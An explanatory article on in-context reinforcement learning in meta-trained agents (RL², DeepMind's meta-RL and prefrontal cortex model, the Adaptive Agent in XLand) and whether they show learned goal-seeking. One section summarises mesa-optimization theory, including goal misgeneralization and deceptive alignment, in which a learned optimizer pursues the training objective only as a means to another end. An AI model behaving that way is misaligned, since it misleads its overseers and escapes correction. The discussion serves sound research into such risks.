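# In-context reinforcement learning in meta-trained agents, and whether it shows learned goal-seeking

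## Background: learning without changing weights, and the worry about learned optimizers

In-context reinforcement learning is a trained neural network's ability to improve at an unfamiliar task by trial and error without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network receives a running record of its actions and the rewards that followed, and its choices improve as the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2016. The name came later, with work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

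*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) uses a working definition that requires the context to carry evidence from the task, and that evidence to shift later decisions in a direction that suits the task. Responding to a prompt is not enough to meet this definition.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside such a network. Some think training has produced a second learning algorithm, which runs inside the network and may pursue an objective that nobody chose. Others think the network applies one fixed rule, which happens to work well, to a growing input.

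### A bandit with an unknown better arm

Reinforcement learning trains an agent using reward, a number the environment returns after each action. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A bandit is about the simplest task of this kind: the agent chooses repeatedly among several arms with unknown rewards. *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) used a version with two arms and ten pulls. One arm, chosen at random before the first pull, always gives a reward of 1, and the other always gives 0. A policy without memory must use the same probabilities on every pull, so it averages 0.5 per pull, or 5 in total, whatever those probabilities are. A policy with memory can try either arm once, then stay if it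 gives a reward and switch if it doesn't. This strategy averages 0.5 on the first pull and gets 9 from the rest. The networks that Alver and Precup trained behaved this way and averaged 9.5.

The agent has to remember which arm it pulled as well as the reward it received, because it can't tell which arm is better from either record alone.

The problem is harder when rewards are noisy. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used two-armed bandits in which each arm had its own probability of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gave 0. The experimenters drew new probabilities for each task, uniformly between 0 and 1, and allowed 100 pulls. Suppose the left arm has given a reward on three pulls out of four and the right arm has failed on its only pull. The left arm looks better, but a single failure is weak evidence. Trying the right arm again may mean missing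 a reward now, but what the agent learns could earn it more over the 95 pulls that remain. With only one pull left, it would have no chance to use what it learned. A policy must take past pulls and their results into account to manage this trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

Performance is usually measured by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the better arm. Under these payoffs the better arm gives a reward two times in three on average, so an agent that knew in advance which arm was better would collect about 67 points in 100 pulls. An agent without memory collects 50, so its regret is about 17 points, which is the most that learning can add on this task.

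Wang and colleagues also checked that their network relied on past rewards. When they removed only the reward from its inputs, performance fell to chance. This shows that the network needed reward as information, but it doesn't show that reward was its goal.

A trial is one attempt at a task, here a single pull. An episode is the whole run of trials on one task, here all 100 pulls. The agent's memory carries over from one trial to the next and resets when the episode ends. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) uses the words this way, with trials that last 10 to 40 seconds in a simulated 3D world. Many of the original papers, including *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), swap the two words.

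### The part of the situation the agent cannot see

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, where the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next, so a policy can choose actions from that state alone. The bandit breaks this assumption from the agent's perspective, because the agent never observes which arm is better, even though this determines every payoff.

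This sort of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains how the definition applies. The full state consists of the identity of the task, which is hidden from the agent, and the ordinary state within the task, which the agent sees. At each step the agent observes that ordinary state, its own last action and the reward that followed. The reward has to be an observation here because the reward function is one of the unknowns, whereas in many POMDPs the agent doesn't observe the reward and is only scored by it.

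According to the standard theory of POMDPs, the best policy depends on either the entire history or a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything in the history relevant to the hidden part of the state. For the noisy bandit, the four counts of payoffs and failures on each arm are sufficient. The order of the outcomes does not matter, and the sum of the counts gives the number of pulls used. Another sufficient statistic is a probability for each task the agent might be in, updated by Bayes' rule after every pull. A network that plays the bandit well must therefore carry, in some form, something at least approximately equivalent to the four counts.

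### The objective of meta-training

Meta-training is training over many tasks so that the network adapts quickly to a new one. Stripped of refinements, its objective is

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; M,\; a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\right]\right]
$$

Here $M$ is a task drawn from the distribution $p(M)$, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The policy $\pi_\theta$ selects the action $a_t$ from $h_t$, the history of observations, actions and rewards so far in the episode. The inner sum is the total reward $r_t$ over the $T$ steps of the episode, including all its trials. The inner expectation averages over randomness within a task, and the outer expectation averages over tasks. The objective is to find the weights that maximize total reward per episode, averaged over tasks.

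The version in Beck and colleagues discounts later rewards and can leave the first few trials out of the sum. An agent can explore more boldly during this free period because failures there don't lower the total. Duan and colleagues point out that maximizing the total is equivalent to minimizing regret, because the best possible score on a task does not depend on the weights, so each point gained reduces regret by one point.

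The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they are the same on the last pull as on the first. Any difference in how the agent treats an otherwise identical situation must come from $h_t$.

The formula also contains no term for learning. If the left arm were better in every task, a network that always pulled left would reach the maximum, and training would not favour anything more sophisticated. Adaptation increases reward only because different tasks require different behaviour and the network has to infer which task it faces from its past actions and rewards.

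Moeini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pretraining. Reinforcement pretraining follows an objective like the one above, while supervised pretraining teaches the network to reproduce the actions in recorded data. A network trained with supervised pretraining can still improve from reward at test time, even though its training did not select directly for reward. Any argument that such a network must have acquired reward as a goal has to account for this.

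### Outer training and inner learning

Two processes here are called "learning". Outer training slowly changes the weights over many tasks. Inner learning is improvement within one task while the weights stay fixed. In their two-armed bandit experiment, Wang and colleagues ran outer training for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, or two million pulls in total. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes, with 100 pulls in each to find the better arm.

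Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the division of labour with a racing game whose tracks vary in how slippery they are. How to read the screen, when to brake and how to take a corner are the same on every track, so outer training can build them into the weights. The agent can learn how slippery the current track is only by driving on it.

During outer training, the training algorithm uses each reward to adjust the weights, and the network also receives that reward as an input on the next step. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input. It can no longer reinforce anything in the ordinary sense, and its effect depends on how the weights process it.

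The inner learner must store what it has learned somewhere other than the weights, and where depends on the architecture. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of activations that it recomputes at every step from the previous state and the newest input. After fifty pulls, the hidden state is the network's only record of them, so it has to compress what happened. The experimenter resets this state at the start of each episode. A transformer receives the record itself, up to the length of its context window, and processes it again before each action. It has less need to compress, but it loses evidence that falls outside the window unless some summary remains. In both cases, any adjustment must come from the forward pass, the computation that turns the network's input into its output, a point *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) makes about fixed-parameter agents generally. Clearing the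 hidden state or the context therefore returns the agent to where it was before the first pull.

The same network can therefore be described accurately in two ways. Its policy never changes if we treat it as a function from the whole history to an action, but it changes after every informative reward if we treat it as a function from the present observation to an action. Wang and colleagues favour the second description, and in their account the recurrent network comes to implement its own reinforcement learning procedure, separate from the one that trained it. Moeini and colleagues more cautiously treat the claim that the forward pass runs such an algorithm as a hypothesis about why these agents generalize. The fact that the network's function is fixed does not refute this claim, because Beck and colleagues define any reinforcement learning algorithm as a function from data to a policy,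 and a textbook algorithm is just as fixed. Settling the dispute requires knowing what the network computes and how far that computation carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

### Learned optimizers and their objectives

The standard vocabulary for the worry about such networks comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how a system works, so good results alone do not make it an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimizing, and the cap itself runs no search.

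Gradient descent, the usual method of outer training, is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its selection criterion the base objective. For the agents described above, the base objective is the expected total reward $J(\theta)$. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective its own search uses is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the kind of algorithm the network runs and does not imply that the network contains a small agent.

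If training gives a network only well-tuned heuristics, with no search among them, the network has no mesa-objective. It still has what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the objective it appears to pursue judging only by its actions. Even a bottle cap, which does no search, has a behavioural objective in this sense. The distinction matters for in-context learners, because Hubinger and colleagues single out work on them as the closest existing work to producing mesa-optimizers. Rising reward over an episode is evidence about a learner's behaviour, but it does not show whether a search for reward produces that behaviour.

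If a network has a mesa-objective, nobody wrote it down. Training kept it because the network that had it scored well, and many different objectives can score equally well on the same tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the wrong thing. Such a mismatch could be dangerous in a capable system because the agent would competently pursue an end its designers did not intend, whereas an agent that broke down in new surroundings would achieve little. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the problem, noting that the two objectives need to agree only on the training data. Its example is human evolution, which selected for offspring and produced people who use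 contraception.

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective also agrees with the base objective in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if they agree only on the training data. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the designers want. They are most troubled by deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to another end. They described their analysis as speculative and judged that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous mesa-optimizers.

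The red-door problem has a bandit version. Suppose a lamp hangs over the better arm in every training task, and after training someone moves it to the worse arm. One network pulls the lit arm, mostly fails, and switches to the other. It may be searching for reward, or it may be following a fixed rule that treats a run of failures as a sign that the other arm is better. A second network keeps pulling the lit arm until the episode ends. It behaves as if it had a goal of its own, but it may equally have only a reflex that ties the lamp to an action, since nothing more elaborate would have earned more reward while the lamp was reliable. So when a frozen network learns from reward, this behavior doesn't show whether training made it seek reward, seek a goal of its own, or do neither.

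## RL² and the prefrontal cortex model

Two groups published nearly the same method in November 2016. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called theirs RL² because it uses reinforcement learning to produce a reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning. Duan's group mostly used tasks with little structure and compared its networks with hand-designed algorithms, while Wang's group built regularities into its tasks to see whether a network would exploit them. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick proposed that part of the brain learns in the same way.

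### How RL² works

The agent in RL² is a single recurrent network. At each step it receives four inputs: the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if a trial has just ended and 0 otherwise. In a maze, the flag makes it possible to tell apart being returned to the start for a new trial and walking back there. The network uses these inputs and its hidden state to compute a probability for each available action.

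Training repeats the following steps:

1. The experimenter draws a task, such as a maze with a hidden target, and clears the hidden state.
2. The agent acts until the trial ends.
3. The agent goes back to a starting position for the next trial. The task stays the same and the hidden state carries over.
4. After a fixed number of trials the episode ends, and the next one begins with a new task.
5. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights to increase the total discounted reward per episode.

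Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimization for the last step. This standard method limits how far one update can move the policy, and it is not specific to learning how to learn.

The adaptation comes from carrying the hidden state over between trials and counting reward across the whole episode. If training credited each action only with reward from the same trial, exploration that helped only in later trials would get no credit. An agent that searches efficiently on the first trial scores more on the rest, and the episode total includes those gains. As Hoppmann and Scholz point out, the objective therefore implicitly rewards exploration, and RL² needs no separate bonus for it.

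### Tests on bandits, random tasks and mazes

Duan and colleagues began with the same kind of noisy bandit that Wang and colleagues used, but with 5, 10 or 50 arms instead of two. They compared RL² with several algorithms that people had designed for such problems. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$
\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}}
$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, $t$ is the current step and $c$ is an adjustable constant. The second term is a bonus for arms the agent has rarely tried. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff probability for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index gives each arm a score such that pulling the highest-scoring arm is Bayes-optimal when play never ends and later rewards count for less. The greedy method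 pulls whichever arm has the best average so far.

The comparison was fair to the older methods. Thompson sampling and the Gittins index received the true distribution of payoffs, and the experimenters tuned the adjustable constants separately for each setting. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits in five of the nine settings.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
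|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The ten-pull result is weak evidence about exploration, because the greedy method does almost as well as RL². With 100 pulls, the greedy method falls well behind, so RL² must be balancing exploration and exploitation. Its small lead over the Gittins index with ten arms doesn't mean it beat the best possible strategy, because the index is optimal for play that never ends and Duan and colleagues could only approximate it. They trained RL² on tasks of exactly 100 pulls.

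RL² did worst with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it finished about 25 points behind the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index, and this network matched the index. The architecture could therefore implement a better inner learner, but outer training by reinforcement learning had not produced the weights for it.

Bandits require no planning, because a pull never changes which options come next. Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on a harder problem, using random tasks with ten states and five actions, in which each action led to other states with unknown probabilities and gave noisy rewards. Each trial lasted ten steps. With ten trials per task, RL² earned 156.2 on average, against 150.2 for the best of the hand-designed methods and 138.1 for posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to such tasks. In those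 100 steps, an agent can visit each of the 50 combinations of state and action only twice on average, and Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² did well because it stopped exploring sooner. With 100 trials per task, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by an optimistic variant of posterior sampling. Duan and colleagues took this as a sign that outer training becomes harder as episodes get longer.

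The last experiment put the agent in a simulated maze, where it had to find a red block using small colour images of the view from its own position. The maze and the block stayed in place for two trials, and training used 1,000 layouts. On 1,000 separately generated layouts, the best trained network averaged 52.4 steps in successful first trials and 39.1 in successful second trials. The second trial was as short as the first or shorter in 91.7% of mazes. In larger mazes than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, but the second trial matched or improved on the first in only 71.4% of them.

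The agent sometimes forgot where the block was and searched for it again. When the experimenters allowed five trials in the small mazes, the average rose slightly to 42.6 steps on the third trial and stayed near 44 after that, so the agent kept most of its gain but did not improve further. This fits a routine of searching once and then returning, which is all that two-trial training rewarded. Results varied greatly with the random starting weights, and the figures above come from the best run.

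### What the DeepMind group added

Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks with advantage actor-critic. The network has two outputs, a set of action probabilities and an estimate of the reward still to come. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is a reward prediction error. The algorithm is model-free, meaning it adjusts action probabilities without building a model of how actions lead to states and rewards.

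On two-armed bandits with independent payoffs, a network of just 48 recurrent units had less regret than Thompson sampling and a UCB algorithm, though more than the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues were more interested in bandits whose two payoff probabilities summed to 1. A failure on the left arm is then evidence for the right arm, evidence that standard bandit algorithms can't use. Networks trained on these linked bandits came close to the Gittins index. They beat networks trained on independent arms when the arms were linked, but did worse than them when the arms were independent. Training had built the assumption that the arms are linked into the inner learner.

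Networks trained on easy bandits (payoff probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9) or medium ones (0.25 and 0.75) also did well on hard ones (0.4 and 0.6). Training on hard bandits transferred relatively poorly to the others. The probabilities added up to 1 in all these bandits, so this is generalization within one family of tasks.

Another experiment tested whether a network would give up immediate reward for information. One of eleven arms gave a reward of 5, and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. The agent had five pulls. Pulling the eleventh arm first earned 0.55 on average, but each of the four remaining pulls could then earn 5, for an average total of 20.55. Searching through the other arms earned 11 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then switched directly to the best one. Thompson sampling never pulls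 the eleventh arm, because it always pulls the arm that would be best if its current guess were right, and the eleventh arm is never the best.

The informative arm was the same one in every episode, so outer training could have fixed the first pull in the weights, along with a mapping from each payoff to an arm. Pulling that arm first looks like a deliberate choice to gather information, but the network need not have worked out during the episode that the information was worth giving up immediate reward.

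### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free learning, which strengthens actions that were followed by reward, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of where actions lead. Each trial begins with a choice between two actions, A and B. In the 2016 version, A led to state X and B to state Y with probability 0.75, and each led to the other state otherwise. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The more rewarding state varied at random between episodes, but the transition probabilities never changed.

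Suppose the agent chooses A, reaches Y by the rare route and receives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, whereas a model-based learner raises its estimate of Y's value and switches to B, which leads to Y more often. If Y is the rich state, switching is right because B yields an average reward of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 per trial, compared with 0.30 for A. The two kinds of learner tend to behave differently only after rare transitions.

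| Last trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat the action | Repeat the action |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat the action | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat the action |

A model-free algorithm had trained the network, but with its weights frozen it showed the model-based pattern. After the rewarded rare transition, it became less likely to choose A, whereas the outer algorithm would have strengthened A. This is good evidence that inner learning can follow a different rule from outer training.

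This result is much weaker evidence that the network plans, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it didn't. The network only has to track which state is currently rich. Since the transitions never change, outer training can teach it to choose A if X is rich and B if Y is, so it needs no look-ahead when it chooses. Alver and Precup likewise think that results of this kind make more sense if the hidden state holds a belief about the task. Wang and colleagues expected more varied tasks to produce something between model-free and model-based learning, and they cited earlier networks that had learned to approximate a planning method after training on random mazes.

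The 2018 paper also tested a version in which the rich state could change during an episode. Wang and colleagues examined how choices depended on several earlier trials and argued that the pattern ruled out one model-free explanation. They also found that a planning algorithm's reward prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's. But they had built the planner to track which state was rich, using the task's true structure. A network that had stored a value for each action under each belief about which state was rich would produce much the same errors without planning.

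Experiments on animals face the same difficulty. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice on a two-step task and fitted two models to their choices. One model learned the value of each state and used those values to plan. The other inferred which state was more likely to give a reward, then followed a fixed habit. After adjusting both models so that rewards had more influence than missed rewards, they could not tell the models apart using the mice's choices.

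### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

The 2018 paper used these networks as a model of the brain. In the standard account of reward learning, bursts of dopamine signal a reward prediction error, which strengthens or weakens the connections between neurons. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex showed neurons tracking recent actions, recent rewards and the value of each option. This activity seemed to come from a second reinforcement learning system, and it wasn't clear why the brain would need two.

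Wang and colleagues proposed that one system builds the other. Dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal network over many tasks, and the network's activity then learns quickly within each one. In their account, this second learner emerges when three conditions hold together:

- The network is recurrent, so it has a memory, and its inputs include recent actions and rewards.
- A model-free reinforcement learning algorithm, driven by reward prediction errors, trains its weights.
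- It faces a series of related tasks instead of a single fixed one.

DeepMind told a general audience that dopamine teaches the value of past actions and also helps the prefrontal cortex learn new tasks quickly.

The paper tested the theory by training networks on tasks from published experiments and comparing them with the animals or people in those experiments. In one task, monkeys chose between two targets, and each target became more likely to give a reward the longer a monkey went without choosing it. The networks divided their choices between the targets much as the monkeys did. Their units also encoded the same information as the recorded neurons, including the last action, the last reward and the current value of the choice. The networks behaved similarly with reward probabilities they had not been trained on, though these lay between probabilities used in training.

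A second simulation addressed a puzzling feature of dopamine. Monkeys saw one of two targets on each trial, and only one of the targets was rewarded at any time. When the rewarded target changed, a monkey could discover this from a single outcome on one target. Its dopamine response to the other target then changed immediately, before it had experienced the new outcome there. The simulated network reproduced this effect because its prediction errors depend on its own estimate of future reward, which already reflected that when one target stops being rewarded, the other starts.

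The volatile bandit is the paper's clearest case of an inner learner that differs from its trainer. A simple learner updates its estimate $V$ of an option after each reward $r$ by

$$
V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)
$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the newest outcome counts. If payoffs are stable, a low rate is better because it averages over many noisy outcomes. If payoffs keep changing, old outcomes mislead and a higher rate is better. In an earlier experiment by Behrens and colleagues, people learned faster during volatile stretches of a bandit task than during stable ones.

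The network did the same with its weights frozen. Each test episode had 100 stable trials and 100 volatile ones, in which the better option switched every 25 trials. Wang and colleagues fitted the update rule to ten trials at a time and found higher learning rates in volatile stretches. About 37% of the network's units tracked volatility. The adjustment within an episode is a stronger result than the gap between the fitted rates and the outer learning rate of 0.00005. The fitted rates were orders of magnitude higher, but they scale changes to an estimate, whereas the outer rate scales changes to weights.

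Even so, the network may simply have recognized which of two familiar conditions it was in, since it had trained on 40,000 episodes in which volatility varied. A Bayesian model that knows the task's statistics adjusts its learning in the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that the network contains a learning rule with an adjustable speed. In their 2016 paper, the DeepMind group had already run a similar test and concluded from the fits that the network's algorithm was not exactly this update rule.

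The Harlow task, from a 1949 study of monkeys, requires more than adjusting to a new payoff. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food for six trials, whichever side it was on, and then two new objects replaced the pair. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object to choose. They kept to their first choice if it was right and switched if it was wrong.

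Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen, which the agent selected by turning its view towards them. Successful networks also learned each new pair in one trial, including pairs of photographs that never appeared in training. They still did so in a variant where the unrewarded photograph changed on every trial. The inner learner could therefore treat an image it had never seen as the rewarded object. The rule that one image stays rewarded was the same in every episode, so outer training could build it into the weights over thousands of episodes.

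Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance. All 50 met the three conditions that Wang and colleagues describe as sufficient for a second learner to emerge, so meeting them didn't reliably produce a fully successful one. The failures don't refute the theory, because part of the difficulty was learning to see the images and to keep facing the screen.

### Tests of the theory in animals

Neuroscientists have taken the theory seriously, and the 2023 review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* repeats it with approval. But a simulation that matches existing recordings is only limited support for the theory. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested it directly in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* and described the earlier evidence as scarce.

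Hattori and colleagues trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose payoffs reversed every 60 to 80 trials. The theory predicts that mice need changes in neural connections to get better at the task over many sessions, but not to follow the payoffs from trial to trial once they are experts. To test this, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Blocking the enzyme throughout 30 training sessions slowed the mice's progress, while blocking it in expert mice had no detectable effect. Silencing the region's activity in expert mice, however, largely removed the influence of past rewards on their choices.

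This is the separation between outer training and inner learning that the theory predicts. The separation isn't complete, because the light blocked only one form of plasticity in one region, as Hattori and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also didn't test whether dopamine drives the slow changes. A reward stayed at a spout until the animal collected it, so returning to a neglected side was useful. The networks trained for comparison learned to do this, but the mice apparently did not.

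Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, followed prefrontal activity in four rats as they learned a new rule about reward. While a rat stayed in one area of a maze, the chance of reward there fell by 80% with each return to a spout, and recovered only when the rat went elsewhere. Early on, a reward made the rats' neural activity shift towards staying. After several days, the activity shifted towards leaving even after a reward, because the rats had learned that rewards in the area were running out. Sun and colleagues see this as support for the theory, though they did not examine the connections between neurons.

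The mouse study by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues poses a harder problem. Its dopamine recordings distinguished between the two models, which the mice's choices could not do. A reward in one state reduced the dopamine response to the other state on the next trial, as expected if the mice were inferring which state was more likely to give a reward. This fits the 2018 account, in which dopamine signals reflect what the prefrontal network has inferred. But stimulating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome didn't change the mice's later choices.

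This result is compatible with the basic theory, because information about a reward could reach the prefrontal network through another signal, such as taste. The 2018 paper also suggested, alongside a simulated dopamine intervention, that dopamine itself might carry this information, and the result counts against that suggestion. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also reproduced their findings with a network that departs from the second of the three conditions. In their model, the cortex learns to track the hidden state by predicting its next observation, and reward prediction errors train only a separate system, representing the basal ganglia, that learns values and chooses actions. The memory that makes fast adaptation possible therefore develops without training on reward prediction errors.

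## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The first RL² agents adapted within narrow families of tasks, such as bandits and small mazes. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the same method to billions of tasks in a simulated 3D world. For their agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), they kept the multi-trial episodes of RL² but changed the type of memory, the training algorithm and how training tasks were chosen.

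### Tasks with hidden rules

The world, XLand 2.0, contains walls, cubes, spheres and pyramids in three colours. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward in every frame in which the goal is true. If the object it needs does not exist at the start, the agent has to make it using production rules, which replace certain objects with others when a condition holds. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube as soon as they come within a metre of each other.

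The team's program generated each single-player task by picking a goal and a chain of one to four rules leading to it. It then added up to ten distracting objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up something the agent needs, and hid parts of the rules at random. The agent might be shown that two objects combine but not whether they must touch, or it might be shown only that a rule exists. The system allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. For the main single-player agent, the team drew training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules.

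At each step AdA receives:

- a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels from its own viewpoint
- whether it is holding an object, how far away that object is and how hard it is gripping
- its previous action
- the reward from the previous step
- six numbers encoding the goal: whether it is negated, which relation it involves, and the shape and colour of two objects
- an encoding of up to 16 production rules, with markers in place of the hidden parts
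- the number of trials left (exact up to five), the length of a trial, and the time until the current trial ends and the last one begins

AdA's input includes an encoding of its goal, so it mostly has to discover how to achieve that goal, whereas a bandit player can learn which arm to prefer only from reward. If AdA pushes two objects together and both vanish, it has learned something useful even though the reward stayed at zero. Improvement over trials therefore doesn't show whether the goal encoding or the reward drives AdA's behaviour.

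### How the team trained it

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores the inputs to each of its layers and attends to them at later steps. Each of its six layers stores inputs from 300 earlier steps. Because these inputs already carry information from further back, the memory can in principle reach back 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length.

The training algorithm, Muesli, makes the network predict what will happen over the next few steps. From the transformer's output at step $t$, a small recurrent network predicts rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead. Training reduces three errors:

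$$
L_r=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\left(\hat r_i^{\,t}-r_{t+i}\right)^2,\qquad
L_v=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\left(\hat v_i^{\,t}-G_{t+i}\right)^2,\qquad
L_\pi=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{CMPO}}^{t+i}\,\middle\|\,\hat\pi_i^{\,t}\right)
$$

The symbols with hats are predictions. The first loss compares predicted rewards with the actual rewards $r$, and the second compares predicted values with $G$, an estimate of the discounted future reward. In the third, $\pi_{\mathrm{CMPO}}$ is a version of the current policy that gives more probability to actions that look better than average, and KL measures how far the predicted probabilities are from that policy's. Muesli also adds a term that more directly makes such actions more likely.

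The team call this model-based reinforcement learning, but AdA samples each action directly from the policy output, without first searching through predicted futures. Any planning it does must therefore happen in computations that the network learned.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so the team tried two ways of selecting them. No-op filtering tests each candidate task with both the agent and a policy that does nothing. It keeps the task if the do-nothing policy scores poorly and the agent behaves differently from that policy, gets varying scores, and has room to improve. Prioritized level replay, which the team used for the main agent, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's value predictions are least accurate. It counts only errors in the last trial, because large errors early in an episode may reflect exploration.

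The last part of the training method is distillation, in which one network learns to match another's action probabilities. For its first four billion steps, AdA chose its own actions but also learned to match a smaller teacher, which the team had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. The main single-player agent had 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps, while even the longest test episode lasted only a few thousand. Training the teacher and student took about five weeks in total on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and AdA was still improving when training ended.

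### One task from exploration to refinement

In the hand-written task Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts with none. One hidden rule turns the right pair of objects into a black cube when they touch, and a second makes a wrong pair vanish. The two pairs share an object, so combining the wrong pair first destroys something the agent needs. The layout also has one-way drops and blocks much of the agent's view.

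The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes an episode of three trials on this task. In the first, AdA tries a combination that leads to a dead end and scores 0. In the second, after 20 seconds of experience, it makes the cube and scores 13. In the third, it scores 16. AdA accumulates reward for as long as it holds the cube, so the higher score means it got the cube sooner. Each trial starts from the same state except for the direction AdA faces, so it can reuse what it remembers about where things are.

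The team describe the early trials as hypothesis-driven exploration, which is an interpretation of AdA's movements. An agent that tried one pair, remembered the result and then tried another would move in much the same way without representing any hypothesis about the rules. According to the project's website, the recordings there show common patterns, and AdA does not behave like this in every episode.

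Four tasks called Same Signature give a clearer reason to think adaptation is necessary. They have the same world, objects and number of hidden rules, so AdA's inputs are identical at the first step, and it can find out which task it faces only by acting. The solutions differ, and one task requires destroying an object before making the one in the goal.

### Results on new tasks

The main evaluation used 1,000 generated tasks with layouts and combinations of goals and rules that were absent from training. The score is the reward in the last trial divided by the best reward that a version of AdA achieved after further training on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore equals that version's best reward, which may not be the highest possible.

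AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks with one trial and on 72% with 13. The 20th-percentile score, which AdA equalled or beat on four-fifths of the tasks, rose from 0.04 to 0.61. Extra trials improved performance on over 80% of the test set, although training episodes had never contained more than six trials. An agent trained only on single-trial episodes did no better than AdA on a first attempt, so learning to adapt had not made AdA's first attempts worse.

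These gains from inner learning are large, but the training and test tasks belong to one family. The same program generated both from the same shapes, relations and types of rule. AdA also succeeded on 40% of tasks at the first attempt, which shows that outer training had already put considerable ability into the weights.

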